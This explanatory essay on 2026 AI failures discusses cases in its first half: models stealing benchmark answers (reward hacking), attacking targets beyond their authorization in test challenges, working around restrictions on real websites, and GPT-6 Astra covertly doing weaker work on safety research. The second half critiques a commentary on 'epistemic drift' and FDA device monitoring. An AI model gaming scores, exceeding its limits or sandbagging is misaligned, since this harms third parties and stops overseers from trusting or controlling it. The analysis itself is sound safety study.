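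This is a clear case of reward hacking, because stolen answers raise a score while making it worthless as a measure of ability. The models were serving the task in the narrow sense that they were trying to do well on it. Four days of effort also suggests a steady aim within the run, but it doesn't show how often other runs would have gone the same way.

OpenAI later drew on the incident to build a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The ranking was reversed in UK AISI's 100 challenges, where Sol attacked in 7 percent and Astra in 32 percent. Results for Anthropic's models also differed between tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's re-creation, but attacked in 1 percent or less of UK AISI's challenges.

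Astra may have attacked partly because it recognized the simulation and thought nobody could get hurt. In 89 percent of its attempts at UK AISI's challenges, it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Whatever the reason, when a model never fails on one test but fails a third of the time on a similar one, we can't use either result to predict how consistently it will behave in the next incident.

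Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes less dramatic conduct than the hacking incidents. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. As in the hacking incidents, the model put finishing the task ahead of its limits. Several cases with the same tendency hint at a consistent cause, but they come from different tasks, and confirming the cause would require running the same task repeatedly.

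### Mishaps, or models that want high scores?

Many people first blamed Anthropic's incidents on misconfiguration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" but an environment that had misinformed the model. Anthropic had similarly told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The letter is quoted in a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, which thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

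The configuration mattered. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner had cut off the internet as intended. But a misconfiguration can't explain the attack during UK AISI's test, where internet access was deliberate, or why Mythos 5 attacked in 83 percent of replays when other models in the same situation attacked in 13 percent or fewer.

Anthropic itself gave up this view. In its September assessment, it regretted relying on the models' stated beliefs and faulted the models for reasoning biased towards continuing and for recklessness in pursuit of the task. One of its experiments is especially hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the package incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted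 the evidence that way in about 1 percent of its actions.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that training produces models that pursue high scores. If he is right, a model will follow the rules when that is a good way to score and look for other ways when it isn't. His account fits the circumstances of the two July attacks well. Mythos 5 turned to the GitHub project after the intended methods had failed, and in UK AISI's challenges it held back mainly because of practical obstacles. His account also fits the theft of benchmark answers at Hugging Face.

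A desire for high scores would be a consistent failure that developers trained in by mistake, the exception Hägele and colleagues allowed for. The July attacks support their advice about reward hacking better than they support the prediction about accidents.

Some of the evidence fits Christiano's argument less well. UK AISI made edits telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer had no connection with the test. Attacking an unrelated project can't win the flag, so a model that pursued only a high score should have dropped the attack and tried something else. Momentum better explains why Mythos 5 persisted. Anthropic also searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found examples from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and receives scores, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. This is some evidence that the scores did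 not directly reward the habit. UK AISI still suspects training that favors finishing tasks, but acknowledges that its evidence is indirect.

### A model that held back

The hardest case for Christiano's argument is a model that held back on safety research without disclosing it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when a coding task was framed as safety research, and about 16 percent when a matched task was framed as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

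A model aiming only for high scores would have tried equally hard under both descriptions. The behavior didn't serve the assigned task either, so it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of that work involved teaching models to evade monitoring. This makes it the closest of the 2026 cases to an untrained goal. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, and secretly doing poor work because of a moral objection seems to qualify.

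A milder reading is that OpenAI trained the model to have scruples and the model applied them where OpenAI didn't want it to. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

An accident is less likely, because random lapses should be about as common under either description. A difference between averages is a consistent effect, even if the model holds back on only some attempts. But error-incoherence would not have detected it. If each item is either completed or not, the measure can be at most 0.10 for the safety tasks and 0.16 for the others, so most of the error is bias in both cases, and nearly all of that bias may come from the difficulty of the work. To separate reluctance from inability, OpenAI had to keep the work the same and change the purpose described to the model.

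## What did the May commentary object to, and do existing rules share the gap?

Jennifer Kinne wrote her May 2026 commentary for organizations that use AI in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and research. She argues that the *Hot Mess* paper leaves out the failure these organizations should worry about most, in which a model stays consistent while its answers gradually become less accurate.

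Kinne's argument may be right, but she has a commercial interest in detecting this failure. According to the note below her article, she is the founder of VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting it, and she ends the article by saying that standard evaluation practice doesn't yet have rigorous tools for the job.

### Kinne's argument

Kinne says the finding that outputs vary more on complex tasks is valuable, and she considers the paper sound by the standards of a machine learning conference. She objects to the conclusions people may draw from it about how to govern AI.

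Kinne thinks the measure captures whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need well-defined targets, such as answer keys and unit tests, but she thinks they overlooked what this means for governance. Much of the work in regulated fields is open-ended and changes over time, so it has no answer key. She concludes that high variance on benchmarks doesn't justify the word "incoherence" and can't support advice to organizations. Critics on LessWrong had already objected to the word in February on the same grounds.

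Kinne then describes epistemic drift, a failure she places between the paper's two kinds. The model looks consistent and passes standard validation, but its outputs move a little further from the truth each time, always in the same direction. The errors aren't random, and the model isn't pursuing a wrong goal. She writes that it operates "coherently within a reference frame that is not following reality".

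She suspects the drift comes from updates, further training on new data, and training on people's preferences between answers. She argues that organizations typically validate a system once and then assume it stays reliable, so by the time anyone notices the drift, other systems and decisions already depend on the faulty outputs.

Kinne also faults peer review. She thinks reviewers at machine learning conferences check the mathematics but not whether it supports the concepts built on it, so publication gives the prediction more authority than is justified. She doesn't cite any reviews of the paper. The researchers had already revised some of their wording in response to the February criticism, but they kept the inference about goals that Kinne objects to.

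### Does the measure miss drift?

Kinne describes only the variance, which is how closely a model's outputs cluster around their own mean. A consistent departure from known facts would count as bias, the other half of the measure.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest doses of a drug, and the correct dose for a standard test patient is 10 milligrams. At launch, the model's suggestions average 10 milligrams and have a variance of 1. Each of four updates then raises the average by half a milligram without changing the variance:

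| Version | Average dose | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10.0 mg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| After update 1 | 10.5 mg | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| After update 2 | 11.0 mg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After update 3 | 11.5 mg | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 0.31 |
| After update 4 | 12.0 mg | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

If the hospital only compared the model's attempts with one another, it would find no change, because the variance is the same in every row. The change is obvious in the bias. Even the first update would stand out with 30 attempts, the paper's usual number, because an average of 30 typically lies within about 0.2 milligrams of the model's true average. A single attempt could easily miss the first shift, because it is typically off by a milligram, twice the size of that shift.

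Error-incoherence on its own could mislead the hospital, though. It falls from 1 to 0.2 as the model gets worse, and someone who assumes a low figure means a well-behaved system would take this as good news. Anyone using the method to look for drift has to track the bias itself.

Drift like this can still pass validation if the hospital tests for the wrong thing, for example by comparing each version with the one before and accepting any change of less than a milligram. All four updates would pass, although together they add 2 milligrams. If the hospital instead compared every version with the correct dose under the same limit, it would reject the second update.

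The *Hot Mess* experiments could not have shown such drift, because the team tested each model at one point in time and didn't follow any product through its updates. Other researchers could address this by repeating the tests on every new version.

An outdated answer key is harder to deal with. Suppose the model never changes, but new research lowers the correct dose to 8 milligrams. If nobody updates the test, the model still averages 10, which matches the key, so the measured bias is 0. Against the new dose, the squared bias is 4 and the error is 5, the same as after the fourth update. This case fits Kinne's description best, since the model is consistent, passes validation and is wrong. But any test that uses the old key would miss the problem, so the weakness isn't specific to splitting error into bias and variance.

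Kinne is also right about tasks that have no answer key. If a model's summaries of legal disputes slowly came to favor landlords over tenants, its attempts could remain as similar to one another as before. The figures for the open-ended safety questions measure only how much answers vary, so they would not reveal such a shift.

Another problem is that Kinne's definition of epistemic drift requires a model to pass standard validation, so standard validation misses epistemic drift by definition. The same dosing model would have epistemic drift in a hospital that compares each version with the last, but not in one that tests against the correct dose and catches the error. A figure for how often models drift in ways that good tests miss would be more useful, but Kinne gives none.

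The paper's mathematics already covers epistemic drift, as bias that grows over time. But the researchers' two accounts of how AI fails leave out consistent accidents, such as the factory with the faulty pressure gauge or a model that suggests the wrong dose by mistake, so she has found a third kind of failure if she is answering those accounts.

### Did the researchers give this advice?

Kinne says the paper implies that "organizations should focus on preventing accidents rather than constraining misaligned goals". The abstract doesn't support this. Its advice is about research, not about how organizations should govern AI, and it gives more weight to wrong goals that come from training.

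Hägele and colleagues come closer to what Kinne describes in the paper's ethics statement, where they suggest a greater focus on unpredictable accidents "rather than solely defending against coherent malicious behavior". The word "solely" means that organizations should do both, whereas in Kinne's version one replaces the other.

Her reading has some basis in the paper, however. The ethics statement presents the work as a way to inform safer deployment and says that incoherent failures become "more prevalent than systematic misalignment" on tasks that need extended reasoning. This is a stronger claim than the abstract makes, since the abstract predicts more incoherence without saying that it will outweigh consistent failure. A compliance officer who read only the ethics statement might well conclude that consistent errors are the smaller problem.

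The dosing example shows how that could go wrong. A hospital that expects random errors might have the model make 30 suggestions and use their average. After the fourth update, averaging would cut the variance from 1 to about 0.03, but the total error only from 5 to 4.03. Patients would get about 2 milligrams too much nearly every time, and staff might trust the averaged suggestions more because they would hardly vary. Kinne's concern about policy is therefore reasonable, even though the researchers did not give the advice she attributes to them.

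### The medical device recalls

Kinne writes that the pattern is "already visible in healthcare" and cites Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. In November 2024, they checked the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recall events involving only 60 of the devices, and 79 of those events (43.4 percent) happened within 12 months of clearance.

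Kinne correctly reports the 43 percent figure, which is a share of recalls but is easy to misread as a share of devices. Only 3.4 percent of the devices had a recall in their first year. Healthcare Brew (2025) also reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

First recalls became less common as devices got older. They affected 3.4 percent of the devices in the first year, about 1.6 percent in each of the next two years, and about 0.9 percent in each of the two years after that. If drift were the explanation, we would expect recalls to become more common as errors built up. The pattern looks more like devices that were faulty from the start. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that the FDA's clearance process may overlook early performance failures.

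The causes don't point to drift either. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delays or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical ones. The remaining two fall under the study's only other category, changes made after the device went on sale. Drift could have caused some of the 109 errors, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

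Kinne also writes that the recalled devices were disproportionately ones that had not undergone clinical trials. Lee and colleagues compared devices with and without any reported clinical validation, which could be a trial or a test on existing patient data. Devices without validation had higher odds of a recall. But among the recalled devices, those with a trial averaged 2.0 recalls each and those with a test on existing data averaged 1.9, so the study doesn't show that trials in particular made the difference. A device's odds of recall depended even more on whether its maker was publicly traded.

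In a newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The most commonly reported problem with the recalled devices was how people used them, followed by software faults and wrong or unexpected output. The recall rate was 12.1 percent for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 percent for software sold by itself. Some of these recalls may therefore have had little to do with the AI.

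Neither study is evidence about language models. About three quarters of the devices in the newer study were for radiology, where AI typically analyzes scans. MedTech Dive quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

UpDoc, a product for managing insulin, may be an exception. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared it in December 2025 and that its maker says it uses language models to communicate with patients. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement, but the clearance came more than a year after Lee and colleagues collected their data.

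The recall study does support another of Kinne's points, about what the FDA requires before a device goes on sale. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires makers to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can spread along chains of such comparisons, because many of the older devices had no rigorous clinical validation. The hospital that compared each version of its model with the previous one made a similar mistake. But the pathway isn't an example of regulators relying on consistency, because a device can resemble an older one without giving consistent answers.

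### Have language models drifted?

Kinne doesn't cite any measurement of epistemic drift in a language model. The best-known case that comes close is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had gone through OpenAI's tests before release, and it moved the model's answers in one direction. But the change was sudden, and users noticed it within days, so it wasn't the gradual, hidden process Kinne describes.

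Another partial match is that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on safety research, a pattern the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown. The change between the models was consistent, but it was in how much of the work the model completed, not in whether its answers matched the facts.

Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that AI programs with strong clinical data before release frequently perform worse in real clinical settings. This gap between testing and use can exist from the first day without any drift. To show drift, researchers would have to measure the same system repeatedly over a long period and know the right answers throughout.

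*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from companies, universities and government. One of the papers it cites notes that correct answers for a system in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Workshop participants also asked how to set a baseline for performance, how large a departure from it should prompt action, and how to tell when a model has become stale.

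The NIST report supports Kinne's claim that standard practice lacks good tools for detecting drift. But her heading for the problem, "What no one is measuring", goes too far. The report came out two months before her commentary and lists drift among the main reasons to monitor AI systems after release.

### Do existing rules check a system only once?

Kinne claims that organizations validate a system once and that their governance frameworks rely on consistent outputs. She supports the claim about consistency with no example of a rule that measures agreement between attempts. Her claim about one-time validation is easier to defend, but the gap in the FDA's rules is different from the one she describes.

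She suspects updates above all, and the FDA already regulates these. A manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission before significantly changing a device. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the main exception, a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out planned changes. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the FDA's guidance, reissued in August 2025, covers how to test the changes and which ones still need a new submission.

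The FDA's quality rules are weak when a device gets worse without an update. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, explains that a design change triggers new checks under these rules, but the performance of generative AI may drift without one. In the dosing example, the correct dose fell from 10 to 8 milligrams while the model stayed the same, so nothing would have triggered a new check.

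Products built on another company's language model are also at risk, because the supplier may change the model without the device maker finding out. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts or technical controls.

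That question comes from a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026, nearly three months after Kinne's commentary. But the agency was looking into drift before she wrote. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the request covered ways to identify and address performance drift.

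Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists three ways of monitoring devices that the August paper puts forward. The table applies them to the two versions of the dosing example:

| Monitoring method | Would it reveal that the model's doses have risen? | Would it reveal that the correct dose has fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the tests from before the device went on sale | Yes | Only if someone updates the answers |
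| Having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases | Probably | Yes, if the clinicians know the new dose |
| Watching for changes in the device's inputs and outputs | Yes, if the rise is large enough | No |

The first method avoids the hospital's mistake of comparing each version only with the previous one, because the device has to meet the same thresholds every time. Clinical review is the only one of the three that would reliably catch an outdated answer key, and it would also work for tasks that have no key. But it needs expensive experts, which may be why the FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring.

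None of this is binding yet. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the document as neither draft nor final guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would make monitoring much more important, but Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

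Many of the language models people consult about their health fall outside these rules. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. If one of them drifted from medical facts, the device rules wouldn't require its maker to look for the problem.

Kinne also names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, so it doesn't require organizations to validate a system even once. NIST's 2026 report on monitoring isn't a rule either, but Rao and colleagues reject the idea that a single validation is enough and recommend that organizations keep testing AI systems after release.

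The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting duties on accuracy and on monitoring after sale for high-risk AI systems. Accuracy concerns whether answers are right, not just consistent, and a single check before sale can't fulfill the monitoring duty. But providers don't have to comply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

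### Has the paper influenced policy?

Kinne predicts that officials will cite the paper in guidance documents and that people who have never read it will use it to decide how to deploy AI. She writes that NIST, the FDA, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission increasingly refer to research on AI safety, but she doesn't name any official document that cites this paper.

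These documents offer little evidence either way. NIST published its framework in 2023 and the FDA reissued its guidance on device changes in August 2025, both before the paper appeared. NIST's monitoring report came out in March 2026, but its authors had stopped adding new literature by mid-December, more than a month before Hägele and colleagues posted the paper online.
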